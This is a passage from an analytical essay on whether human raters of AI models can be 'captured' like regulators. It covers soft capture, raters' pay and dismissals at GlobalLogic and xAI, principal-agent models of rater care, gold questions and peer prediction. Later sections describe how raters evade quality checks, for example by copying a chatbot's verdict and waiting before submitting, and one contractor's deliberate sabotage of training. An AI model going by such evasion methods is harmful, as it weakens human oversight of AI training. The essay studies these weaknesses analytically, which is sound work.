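Information capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and Wagner argues that it can happen even when nobody is trying to manipulate the agency. Her main example is rulemaking on pollution and toxic substances at the EPA, the same agency whose staff Kwak describes as committed to their mission. Loyalty to the public therefore protects against cultural capture much better than it protects against information overload. Wagner writes that even staff who began as true believers may be relieved when industry drafts a rule, because it lets them finish sooner. She bases her argument mostly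 on the incentives the law creates, and she does not suggest that staff give in on every point.

### Reports that cost too much to check

A regulator can depend on a firm's information without being overloaded by it. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) shows with an economic model that a single report can be enough if checking it is expensive. In the model, a government appoints a regulator to report on a firm's production costs, which only the firm can observe. The regulator can pay for its own study or pass on a free but less accurate one from the firm. The government can see that it has received a report but cannot judge its quality, so it pays the regulator the same amount either way.

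The regulator passes the firm's study to the government and saves the cost of doing its own. The firm benefits because a government that is less sure of the firm's costs has to let it keep more profit. Agrell and Gautier call this soft capture. It needs no bribe, threat or promise, because each side gains from what the other would do anyway.

One of their examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates safety in US workplaces. Between 1971 and 2004, the workforce under its rules grew from 58 million to 115 million, while the agency's staff shrank from 2,300 to 2,100. For a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, the agency relied on industry consultants who estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion. Firms actually spent about $228 million to $278 million.

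The regulator in the model wants to save itself effort. But a regulator that cares only about the public can end up in much the same position. Suppose that checking a firm's report costs 10 units of public money. There is a 20 per cent chance that the report conceals a problem, and finding the problem would spare the public 40 units of harm. The expected saving from a check is

0.2 × 40 = 8 units.

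This is less than the cost of 10, so a loyal regulator accepts the report.

A firm that understands this calculation can exploit it by concealing problems worth 49 units instead of 40. The expected saving from a check rises to 9.8 units, which is still less than the 10 units a check costs. Over 100 such reports, the public loses an expected 980 units, but the regulator has made no mistake, because checking them all would have cost 1,000.

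The regulator could do better by committing to check a random tenth of the reports, at a total cost of 100 units, and to penalize any firm it caught. Concealment would be unprofitable if the penalty were more than ten times what the firm gained from it. However, penalizing a firm requires proof that it misled the regulator. Agrell and Gautier assume that nobody can be punished for an inaccurate report, which is realistic for forecasts and cost models because an honest analyst can also get them wrong.

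They consider rewarding the regulator for accuracy instead. Suppose the regulator's own study would be right 90 per cent of the time and the firm's 70 per cent, and the government pays a bonus when the outcome shows the report was right. Doing its own study raises the regulator's chance of the bonus by 20 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 50 units to justify spending 10 units on the study. If the firm improves its study to 80 per cent accuracy, the bonus must be at least 100 units. The firm can therefore make its report just good enough that the government would rather tolerate soft capture than pay to prevent it.

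A regulator's expertise still helps the public, even if the regulator never uses it. In the model, the firm has to supply a more accurate study if the regulator could do a more accurate one itself. Similarly, if checking a report in the worked case cost 5 units instead of 10, the firm would have to keep the expected harm from each report below 5.

Shutting out the industry's information also has a drawback. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models firms that can both win over an official and provide information that reduces uncertainty about policy. The chance to win the official over gives a firm a reason to produce more of this information, so an official whom nobody could sway might know less.

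### Separating these channels from job prospects

A bank examiner may have worked at a bank, know its staff, depend on its data and hope to go back. If the examiner is lenient, it is hard to say which of these was the cause. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that "regulatory decisions are always overdetermined". An official might also favour deregulation because of time spent among bankers or because of an ideology formed long before meeting one. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, describes telling these apart as the hard part of writing about the subject.

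Shared identity may even result partly from job prospects. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) found that, among Australian nursing home inspectors, hopes of a future industry job predicted both identification with the industry and sympathy for its problems. A past industry job predicted neither, although former senior managers tended to be less tough. The Dutch survey did find a link with past jobs, but Veltrop and de Haan did not examine plans to return to the industry. If hoping for a job leads people to identify with an industry, removing the hope should weaken the identification. But people who already identify with an industry may be more likely to want to work in it, which could also explain the correlation.

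One way to separate the channels is to compare regulators' past jobs with their future ones, since a past job cannot be a reward for a later decision. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies*, made this comparison for the US Department of Agriculture, which approves field trials of genetically engineered crops. The study traced the careers of 252 department executives from 1995 to 2010. Because nearly all applications succeeded, it measured approval times, which ranged from less than a day to 452 days.

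Firms received faster approvals while one of their former employees held a senior post at the department. Firms that later hired an official also received faster approvals while that official was in office, but the advantage ended once the official joined the firm. Katic attributes the effect of past jobs to "cognitive capture" and the effect of future jobs to the prospect of employment. The first effect is good evidence that influence does not depend entirely on future rewards. It doesn't show that shared identity is the cause, though, because a former employee may also know the firm's safety record, still talk to old colleagues, or hope to return to the firm.

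US law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare how the two applied identical rules to the same bank. State supervisors were more lenient. A summary of the research, *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, attributes the gap to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money, and reports no support for the revolving door as a cause. The role of resources fits the idea that regulators are more lenient when checking takes more staff and money. But the comparison would not reveal whether job prospects made both groups equally lenient.

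Researchers can therefore show that officials favour firms for reasons other than a future job, but they cannot yet say how much each reason contributes. For raters, it is more useful to know which conditions each reason depends on.

### What each channel requires

| Channel | What it requires | What it can work without |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | A background or role that makes the official feel part of the industry's group | Repeated contact |
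| Status | An official who knows who is making the argument and looks up to them | A common background |
| Relationships | Repeated contact with people who can see what the official decides | A common background |
| Information capture | More material than the official has time to examine, with too few opponents to challenge it | Any sympathy for the industry |
| Soft capture | A report that costs more to check than the check is expected to save | Contact, a common background or an excess of material |

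Relationships are the least likely of these to affect a rater, who judges text on a screen and usually has no dealings with anyone whose product is at stake. The effect of shared identity depends on who the raters are and how the developer treats them. Status might have some effect if an answer sounds like an expert wrote it.

Soft capture requires the fewest conditions. A rater with five minutes to judge an answer that would take an hour to verify is in a similar position to the regulator whose check costs 10 units and saves 8. Even a rater who wants only to be accurate may have to accept the claims in the answer.

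## What raters stand to gain or lose

The argument that raters are harder to capture than regulators depends on raters having no prospect of a future job in the industry. This is probably true of most raters, since they seldom work for the developer and some never learn its name. But they can still lose the work they have, and some took it up hoping for a career in technology.

### Working for an unnamed client

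Developers usually buy ratings from a data company, which recruits the raters, assigns their tasks and pays them. The data company may in turn use staffing firms. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters to Google, employs some of them directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity.

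凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes Katya, a pseudonymous worker who had moved from journalism to content marketing and found that AI had automated much of that work too. After an AI system interviewed her, the data company Mercor offered her a project. She had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Several hundred people on the project were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for a good answer. Managers called the chatbot's developer "the client", and nobody told Katya who it was.

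Two days after Katya started, the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor soon offered her another project, rating conversations between a chatbot and real users. The offer came on a Sunday evening. She signed, the online induction began 45 minutes later, and she worked until she had to sleep.

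A revolving door could hardly work under these conditions. Katya, unlike a US patent examiner, did not know which company she would have been favouring. The firm in De Chiara and Schwarz's model shows that it rewards leniency with jobs, but an anonymous developer cannot show raters this.

In many rating tasks, raters can't be lenient. If both answers in a comparison come from the same model, the rater has to pick one, and neither choice obviously favours the developer. Raters can favour the developer only in tasks where the model can do well or badly overall, such as scoring a single answer or comparing it with a competitor's.

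Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) also make rating a weak qualification for jobs elsewhere. A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity: "You can't give detail because of NDAs, which hurts resumes." The data company that employs a rater may not last either. Sama, which once worked for Meta and OpenAI, is winding down and liquidating its assets, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

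### What the work pays

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The union, which organizes workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, announced the results that September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Both groups campaign for better conditions in data work. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then spread it through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The respondents also included content moderators and writers. For both reasons, the percentages are less reliable for raters in general than for the people surveyed.

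Median pay was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent were paid for time without tasks. A quarter relied on public assistance. The median respondent had been with their employer for one year.

Some raters had been promoted, but most said their employer had not made clear how to advance. A worker with a PhD described colleagues who had been promised raises and were then the first to lose their jobs.

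Of the respondents, 52 per cent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent believed they were training it to replace their own. In the revolving door, an examiner who hopes to join a law firm has a reason to want that firm to prosper. If these respondents are right, their incentive is almost the reverse, because a rater who expects the model to take over the work has, if anything, a reason to want it to improve slowly. This motive is probably weak, since one person's ratings hardly change the pace of improvement.

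Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that firms such as Mercor recruit professionals at $100 an hour or more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports specialist rates reaching $150 or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. By contrast, a Time investigation found in 2023 that OpenAI had paid Kenyan contractors less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content.

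The median of 3,262 rates advertised on a commercial job board was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026 (AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). That is more than three times the survey's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because advertised rates don't reflect how many hours of work are available and the survey reached a different group of people. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour, so many of them probably work part-time.

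With these figures we can apply the earlier test of when leniency pays to a low-paid rater. Full-time employees in the survey, who worked for data companies, reported a median of $21 an hour. At 40 hours a week this is $43,680 a year, or $21,060 more than the median respondent earned. Suppose lenient ratings raised a rater's chance of getting such a job by 5 percentage points. The expected gain over one year would be

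0.05 × $21,060 = $1,053.

If discovery cost the rater a year's earnings of $22,620, a 5 per cent chance of discovery would make the expected penalty $1,131, which is more than the gain. The official in the earlier example stood to gain a $400,000 premium, so only a chance of discovery above about 13 per cent would have deterred him or her. A rater who could find other work quickly would lose less than a year's earnings, and one who expected to keep the better job for several years would gain more. But with a median tenure of one year, few can count on keeping it that long.

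The larger stake for such raters is their current work. Thirty-one per cent of respondents said they had been suspended, and most of those had received no pay while suspended. Others lose the work altogether. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI contractors were fired for using AI tools.

### The GlobalLogic dismissals

Google's raters at GlobalLogic had more reason than most raters to expect a career. According to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), an article based on WIRED's reporting, Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023, and GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000. Many were teachers, writers or people with advanced degrees. Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, was one of the first 25. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025)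 describes him as excited by the prospect of a new career in tech.

GlobalLogic classified Levario as temporary for a year and gave him no paid time off. It eventually offered him a promotion with a small raise, but 70 per cent of the other workers it promoted got no raise. Raters hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 an hour, while GlobalLogic's own super raters earned $28 to $32 for the same work.

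In January 2025 Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's social channels to send all 1,800 colleagues a survey on pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned using those channels during working hours. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi and lost his job in February, within hours of a reply from GlobalLogic's head of human resources. The company later fired another organizer, Michael Bailey, and a worker who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

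In August 2025, more than 200 raters on Google projects lost their jobs without warning. Most worked through GlobalLogic. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and heard only that there was a "ramp-down on the project". Many workers suspected retaliation for their complaints about pay and conditions, and at least two had filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for their own employees.

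Automation is another possible explanation for the dismissals. Internal documents seen by WIRED suggested that GlobalLogic's raters were training a Google system to do the rating itself. A Digitive worker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about rating "AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks". But *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, in Tom's Hardware, points out that it is unclear whether the system was ready to take over in August 2025. The documents therefore show a plan to automate rating, but do not establish whether that plan caused the dismissals.

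None of these explanations involves how strictly the raters judged Google's models, and favourable ratings would not have saved a rater from a shrinking project, a union dispute or automated replacement. The dismissals may still have made raters reluctant to complain, for example about poor instructions. Rachael Sawyer, who joined through a subcontractor, told Fraizer of a "culture of fear" in which people learned that they had lost their jobs when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning.

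Google disputes how much these ratings matter. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, it said that they help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Levario, however, rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Both accounts could be accurate for different tasks. Even ratings used only for measurement could influence which version of a model a developer releases.

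### Raters who do have prospects

Some raters work directly for a developer. Elon Musk's xAI calls its raters AI tutors, and they belonged to its largest team, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*. In September 2025, xAI listed pay of $45 to $100 an hour for the role and had added about 700 people to the team since February, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

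That month xAI laid off at least 500 of them, around a third of the team. It cut off their access to company systems at once and promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November. It also announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, and it was still hiring in June 2026, when *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reported a new vacancy. An xAI tutor could therefore hope to become a specialist or to survive the next round of cuts, and the company whose model the tutor had been rating made both decisions.

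Contractors can move up too, although the examples lead to jobs at the data company. A rater called Alex got a full-time position with GlobalLogic, but she estimated that nearly 80 per cent of her colleagues on the project stayed on contract. AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't say how many raters a developer later hires. They recommend telling workers whether a permanent job is possible, which suggests that many don't know.

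Even if few raters ever get industry jobs, the hope of one could still influence their ratings. Patent examiners acted on such a hope when they favoured firms that never hired them. Among raters, recent graduates with advanced degrees are probably the most likely to have this hope. Bianet lists them among the people who take this work, along with professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and people who rate in the evenings on top of a full-time job. For that last group, rating is extra income, and losing it may matter little.

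Experts can also sell a skill only until machines can mimic it, and acquiring a new one takes years, as Longreads observes in recommending a feature on this work.

Even raters who hope for a job with the developer might not benefit from being lenient. Inaccurate ratings would damage the developer's product, so the developer has a reason to favour accurate raters when hiring, as investment banks did with the credit analysts Kempf studied.

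### Whom raters identify with

AWU-CWA and TechEquity report no measure of identity like the one in the Dutch survey of financial supervisors, but their interviews offer some clues. One GlobalLogic worker wished the public knew "how much slack we as AI workers are pulling to not embarrass these companies", using "we" for the raters and "these companies" for the developers. The same worker thought the models were too unreliable to release. In their survey, 74 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI would help to spread disinformation.

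Working for a famous client does appeal to some raters. A Digitive worker spoke of working "for a trillion-dollar company", then complained that people were sold the idea of great benefits at Google and got no holiday pay or sick leave. Google also denies being the raters' employer, which makes it hard for them to feel part of the company. But people who answer a union's survey are more likely than most to see themselves as separate from management.

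Their original professions influence some raters more strongly. Levario thought his background in education was relevant because he was often grading and correcting answers. Katya was upset that she was now teaching a model to do the work she had lost. A scientist recruited for expertise in biology ended up doing the same tasks as people without a doctorate. A profession's standards give raters little guidance on tasks that don't use its skills.

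Some raters also identify with the role. Alex compared raters to lifeguards on a beach, "there to make sure nothing bad happens". This identity could offer some protection against capture, as it seemed to for the Dutch supervisors, but raters' working conditions make it hard to develop. One GlobalLogic worker had learned to judge a model's answers for accuracy, tone and relevance, and enjoyed it. Then her tasks changed without warning, and she now does something different every day.

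In-house raters are the most likely to identify with the developer. In August 2026, Musk told SpaceX staff that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would learn from their work, and called them its "parents", according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). He was addressing employees in general, and nothing indicates that they saw themselves that way. But people who see a model as partly their own creation may find it harder to judge it severely.

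### Crowdworkers, experts and in-house raters

The premise that raters have no career stake is most accurate for crowdworkers, who do short tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and for low-paid generalists at data companies. They have little reason to favour the model, whether for job prospects or out of a shared identity. But they may depend on it for information. Lauzon said that when GlobalLogic's raters didn't know something, the company told them to ask Gemini, Google's model, instead of doing their own research. In late 2024 Google also stopped encouraging raters to skip specialist answers they lacked the expertise to judge, and told them to rate the parts they understood.

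The developer has more power over these raters than the model does, because the developer controls work that many of them need to pay their bills and can end a project without explaining why.

Expert contractors vary more in how much they depend on the developer. A lawyer with a practice can afford to refuse a project, and knows enough to catch some of the model's errors, at least in their own field of law. An unemployed graduate may depend on the developer as much as any generalist does, and may also hope it will hire them. Experts' mistakes could also have wider effects, because developers now pay many of them to write the criteria for a good answer, and a flaw in a criterion can affect every answer the developer scores with it.

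The premise that raters have no future industry job to protect fails for in-house raters, at least with respect to the developer. It pays them, decides whether they advance and can see how each of them rates. An xAI tutor resembles a firm's internal inspector more than a government regulator. Whether this career stake also makes raters lenient toward the model depends on what the developer rewards. Ambitious raters have reason to look for the model's mistakes if the developer promotes people for finding errors, but to hide them if it prefers people who report that the model is improving.

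The closest counterpart to the revolving door may be the data company's interest in its next contract. Such a company may depend on repeat business from a handful of developers, and repeated dealings sustain the unspoken promises in De Chiara and Schwarz's model. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting where the man in charge of rating projects for Google told raters to work faster or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project. The raters in that meeting had no prospect of a job at Google, but their employer's hope of winning Google's business still affected how they worked.

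## What pay and quality checks give raters reason to do

The Digitive raters whose manager told them to work faster or lose their jobs could comply by reading less carefully. How raters respond to such pressure depends on what the company rewards and what it can detect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that data labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, or that a platform's contracts may select for a certain kind of person.

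### Care as a choice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a principal-agent model in *How Humans Help LLMs*. Economists use such models when someone pays for work whose quality they cannot see directly. Here the company is the principal and the rater is the agent. The rater chooses a level of care, η (eta), the probability of judging any one comparison carefully. Otherwise the rater in effect flips a coin.

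Suppose 90 per cent of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B. A rater who takes care on 80 per cent of comparisons picks A with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

If this rater picks B, the company cannot tell whether the cause was carelessness or an honest minority opinion.

Rating more carefully takes more effort, and each further increase in care takes at least as much added effort as the last. The rater's payoff is the value of the pay minus the burden of the effort, and the company's payoff is the value of careful ratings minus the pay. The rater also dislikes uncertain pay. These incentives don't depend on bad intentions. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as common reasons for poor ratings, but they also expect unchecked raters to drift toward guessing.

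### Checking with an expert or with the rater

Under expert-based monitoring, an expert judges a sample of the rater's comparisons again, and the company counts how often the two agree. If careful raters choose A with probability p and the expert chooses A with probability q, the chance of agreement is

(1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½).

The number c measures how strongly the rater's and the expert's preferences point the same way. When most comparisons are close calls, c is near zero, and careful and careless raters get almost the same score.

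Self-consistency monitoring doesn't need the expert. The company gives the rater some comparisons twice and counts how often the two choices match. A careful rater may occasionally change their mind, which Liu and colleagues represent with a small number δ (delta). The formula is the same except that 1 − δ replaces c. The table shows the agreement rates from the formulas when δ is 0.02, a value Liu and colleagues use in their simulations.

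| Check | Always careful | Careful on 80% of tasks | Always guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear comparisons (p = q = 0.9) | 82.0% | 75.6% | 50% |
| Expert, close comparisons (p = q = 0.6) | 52.0% | 51.6% | 50% |
| Same comparison shown twice | 99.0% | 89.2% | 50% |

When comparisons are close, an expert would need a very large sample to notice that a rater was guessing a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues estimated that in three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal checker who knew the true preference probabilities would need about 100 to 500 comparisons to tell careful raters from careless ones fairly reliably. For a rater who completes 1,000 comparisons a week, that could mean checking several hundred of them. A company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the rating, but their work would need checking too.

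Self-consistency monitoring is cheaper and does not penalize unusual opinions, but it works only if careless raters guess at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer, without reading either, would pass every time. A careful rater who found a wrong answer convincing would pass too, because η measures effort, not whether the rater reached the truth.

### Bonuses and proportional pay

Once the company has a way to check raters' work, it can tie pay to the result. A binary contract pays a base salary, plus a fixed bonus if the rater passes. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checked comparisons in which the rater's choice matched the expert's or the rater's own earlier one.

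A weak check makes either contract expensive. Suppose a rater who takes care η puts in effort worth 100η² dollars a week, and the company wants η to be 0.8. At that level, one more percentage point of care takes extra effort worth about $1.60 and raises the expected share of agreements by c/2 percentage points. A linear contract therefore has to pay about 320/c dollars for a perfect score. That is $327 when the check uses repeated comparisons, $500 when an expert checks clear comparisons, and $8,000 when an expert checks close ones.

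A rater who guessed throughout would collect about half of the $8,000, so the company could avoid overpaying only by charging raters thousands of dollars a week in advance. Low-paid raters could not afford that, since the median worker in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned $435 a week.

Liu and colleagues compare each contract with an ideal in which the company can see η directly. The company's payoff falls short of the ideal because raters dislike risk. Even a careful rater may fail a check by bad luck, and the company has to pay extra to make up for this. With n checked comparisons, the shortfall is

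- Θ(1/√(I n log n)) for a binary contract, and
- Θ(1/(I n)) for a linear contract.

The symbol Θ (theta) means that the shortfall shrinks at this rate as n grows, apart from a constant factor. I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one checked comparison reveals about η. It equals c²/(1 − c²η²), with η at its ideal level. If the company increases n from 100 to 400, the shortfall falls to about a quarter under a linear contract but to about 44 per cent under a binary one. Liu and colleagues prove that no other type of contract can achieve a faster rate than the linear one.

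The quality of the check matters too. With the numbers in the table and an ideal η of 0.8, one repeated comparison is as informative as about 4.5 expert checks on clear comparisons, or more than 1,500 on close ones.

Binary contracts do worse because raters can adjust their care by small amounts. If they could choose only between, say, full care and none, the shortfall would shrink exponentially as n grew. In practice, a rater can estimate the pass mark and take just enough care to clear it, whereas a linear contract still pays for more care beyond that point.

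### Gold questions

The company mixes gold questions, which are tasks with answers fixed in advance, into a rater's ordinary work. These avoid the difficulty with close comparisons because the company can choose questions on which nearly every careful rater would agree.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), by much the same research group, models a company that estimates a rater's care from n gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. If raters kept their care at a fixed level above the pass mark, the uncertainty about whether they would pass would shrink exponentially with n. Because they adjust their care to the test, the uncertainty shrinks only at the rate 1/√(n log n).

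Suppose a careful rater always answers gold questions correctly and a guesser gets half of them right. If the company asks 100 gold questions and pays the bonus for 85 or more correct answers, a rater who takes care on 80 per cent of tasks and guesses on the rest has a 96 per cent chance of the bonus. If the company asks 1,000 questions and requires 850 correct, luck matters less, and the rater can take care on only 74 per cent of tasks and still pass about 97 per cent of the time. The extra questions measure care more precisely, but they also let the rater take less care without losing the bonus. To get more care, the company has to raise the pass mark as well.

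Liu and colleagues say that gold questions should have answers that are as certain as possible and should look like the rest of the work, so that raters cannot save their effort for them. They propose selecting the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident, which human experts can then filter. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, a reward model's choices matched human choices more than 90 per cent of the time on the tenth of comparisons where the model was most confident.

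They then hired 90 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Some gold questions were ordinary comparisons chosen by this method, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. For each type, the researchers compared people who answered every gold question correctly with those who made at least one mistake. The two groups' accuracy on the remaining tasks differed more when the gold questions were ordinary comparisons. A careless person can easily spot an explicit instruction, obey it and go back to guessing.

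The experiment supports using gold questions to find careless raters. It is less informative about careful raters who believe a false answer, because the method deliberately selects comparisons with obvious answers. The method also relies on a reward model trained on earlier ratings. If earlier raters tended to favour confident mistakes, the model may assign high confidence to the wrong answer, and a rater who spots the mistake would fail the gold question unless an expert had removed it. Raters may also guess that the easiest comparisons are the test and take care only on those.

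### Reporting what the checker expects

A rater who earns more by agreeing with a checker can try to predict what the checker will say, instead of judging carefully or guessing.

Imagine a comparison between two answers to a tax question. The rater has looked up the rule and is 70 per cent sure that A is correct. B is longer and sounds more authoritative, and the rater thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the checker will prefer it. The rater gets 50 cents for agreeing with the checker and nothing otherwise. The expected pay is

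- for reporting A, 0.2 × $0.50 = $0.10, and
- for reporting B, 0.8 × $0.50 = $0.40.

The rater earns more by reporting B. The rater's confidence that A is correct doesn't affect the pay, so B would still pay more if the rater were 99 per cent sure instead of 70 per cent. Only a rater who valued an honest report at more than 30 cents would choose A.

The threat of removal can strengthen this incentive. If each disagreement raises the chance of losing the work by one in a thousand, and the rater would need four weeks to find another job at the same $435 a week, a disagreement costs an expected $1.74, more than three times the bonus.

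The same risk appears in Liu and colleagues' formula for expert checks. If careful raters prefer A with probability 0.8 but the expert prefers it with probability 0.2, then c is −0.36. A fully careful rater would agree with the expert 32 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone flipping a coin. Liu and colleagues think such opposed preferences are unlikely across most comparisons. Such preferences could still arise on a particular kind of task, such as one where specialists rate answers and a generalist checks them.

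This incentive could bring the developer's opinions into the ratings even if no one offers a rater a job or a bribe. Raters who learn that reviewers prefer cautious answers will rate those answers higher, whatever they believe. But the same incentive can improve ratings if reviewers are usually right, because raters who try to predict the reviewers' judgments then have a reason to find the right answer.

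Economists have designed payment rules, known as peer prediction, that reward honest reports when nobody can verify the answer. These rules pay raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that the usual guarantees of honesty assume a rater's benefit rises in direct proportion to their score. A bonus for crossing a threshold violates this assumption. They propose a stricter standard, under which no other strategy gives a rater a better chance than honesty of reaching any given score. They also propose a payment rule that meets this standard when raters have two possible observations to report.

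*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) extends the approach to rankings. A rater's pay depends on how many pairs of items they put in the same order as one randomly chosen peer. Yu proves that honesty meets the same strict standard in a broad class of statistical models, including commonly used ones in which people's rankings vary around a shared order.

Paying for agreement therefore doesn't always reward dishonesty. In models like these, a rater's own opinion is the best available clue to what a peer will report. In the tax example, the rater's opinion isn't the best clue, because the rater has checked the rule and expects most others to be misled by the confident tone. The developer most needs reports from raters who have noticed a common mistake, but those raters also have the most to gain by hiding what they noticed.

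### Raters who use AI, and one who picked the worst answer

A rater can also save effort by asking a chatbot which answer is better. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation for the technology site 404 Media. Two contractors said people had lost their work for using AI. One said this happened "all the time" and that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

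Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The evidence establishes that some contractors use language models this way and that companies punish it, but three anonymous accounts cannot show how common it is. GlobalLogic's reported advice to ask Gemini suggests that not all companies discourage it.

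The checks described above are poorly suited to catching a rater who copies a chatbot's choices. A chatbot will probably get most gold questions right, since a reward model can already predict the human choice on such clear comparisons. If it gives the same verdict each time, it will also pass a self-consistency check. Under the internal instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers must judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work and not rely on AI-detection software. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished very quickly. They must not tell contractors why they suspect AI, because this would make it easier to hide. But wording and punctuation can reveal AI use only in written comments, so a rater who copied just a choice between A and B and waited a few minutes would be hard to detect.

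Raters who copy a model's verdict can put the model's own judgement into the feedback that is supposed to correct it. When the model gives a wrong answer that sounds right, a rater may ask the same model or a similar one to judge it and submit its approval as a human opinion, so that training reinforces the error.

The next table covers only comparisons in which the chatbot picks the wrong answer. It assumes that careful raters choose the right one 80 per cent of the time, and shows what happens if a quarter of the raters do something other than rate carefully. The last column gives the right answer's lead in the reward model's scores, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula.

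| What a quarter of raters do | Ratings for the right answer | Score lead |
|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully, like the rest | 80% | 1.39 |
| Choose at random | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| Deliberately pick the answer they think is worse | 65% | 0.62 |
| Copy the chatbot | 60% | 0.41 |

On these comparisons, copying does more damage than sabotage, because a saboteur who misjudges the answers sometimes picks the right one by accident. If more than 37.5 per cent of raters copied, the wrong answer would get the higher score, which could not happen through random guessing, however many raters guessed. On comparisons the chatbot judges correctly, copying would improve the ratings, so a developer that looked only at average accuracy might not notice the problem. The example also depends on the chatbot making the same errors as the model in training, which is most likely when the two are versions of the same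 model.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies and whose behaviour was close to the assumptions of the principal-agent model. This person said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst output to sabotage the training. They had felt guilty about doing the work at all, and doubted that their choices made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too.

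Gold questions should expose someone who regularly picks the worst answer, unless that person recognizes the questions. Self-consistency checks would not, because someone who always picks the worst output gives the same answer twice. This contractor had no career to protect, and so had no reason to please the companies, but also had little reason to rate honestly apart from the risk of losing the work. One person's account is weak evidence about raters in general, but it is a counterexample to the idea that having no stake in the industry makes someone neutral.

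### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an overseer's reports can depend on who pays for them. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

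Under the old system, an auditor could win business by being lenient. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but the required samples alone would have cost about $800 at a typical textile factory, so auditors were probably inventing some of their readings. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles. When independent engineers took their own samples, they found that 59 per cent did.

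For the factories in the treatment group, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
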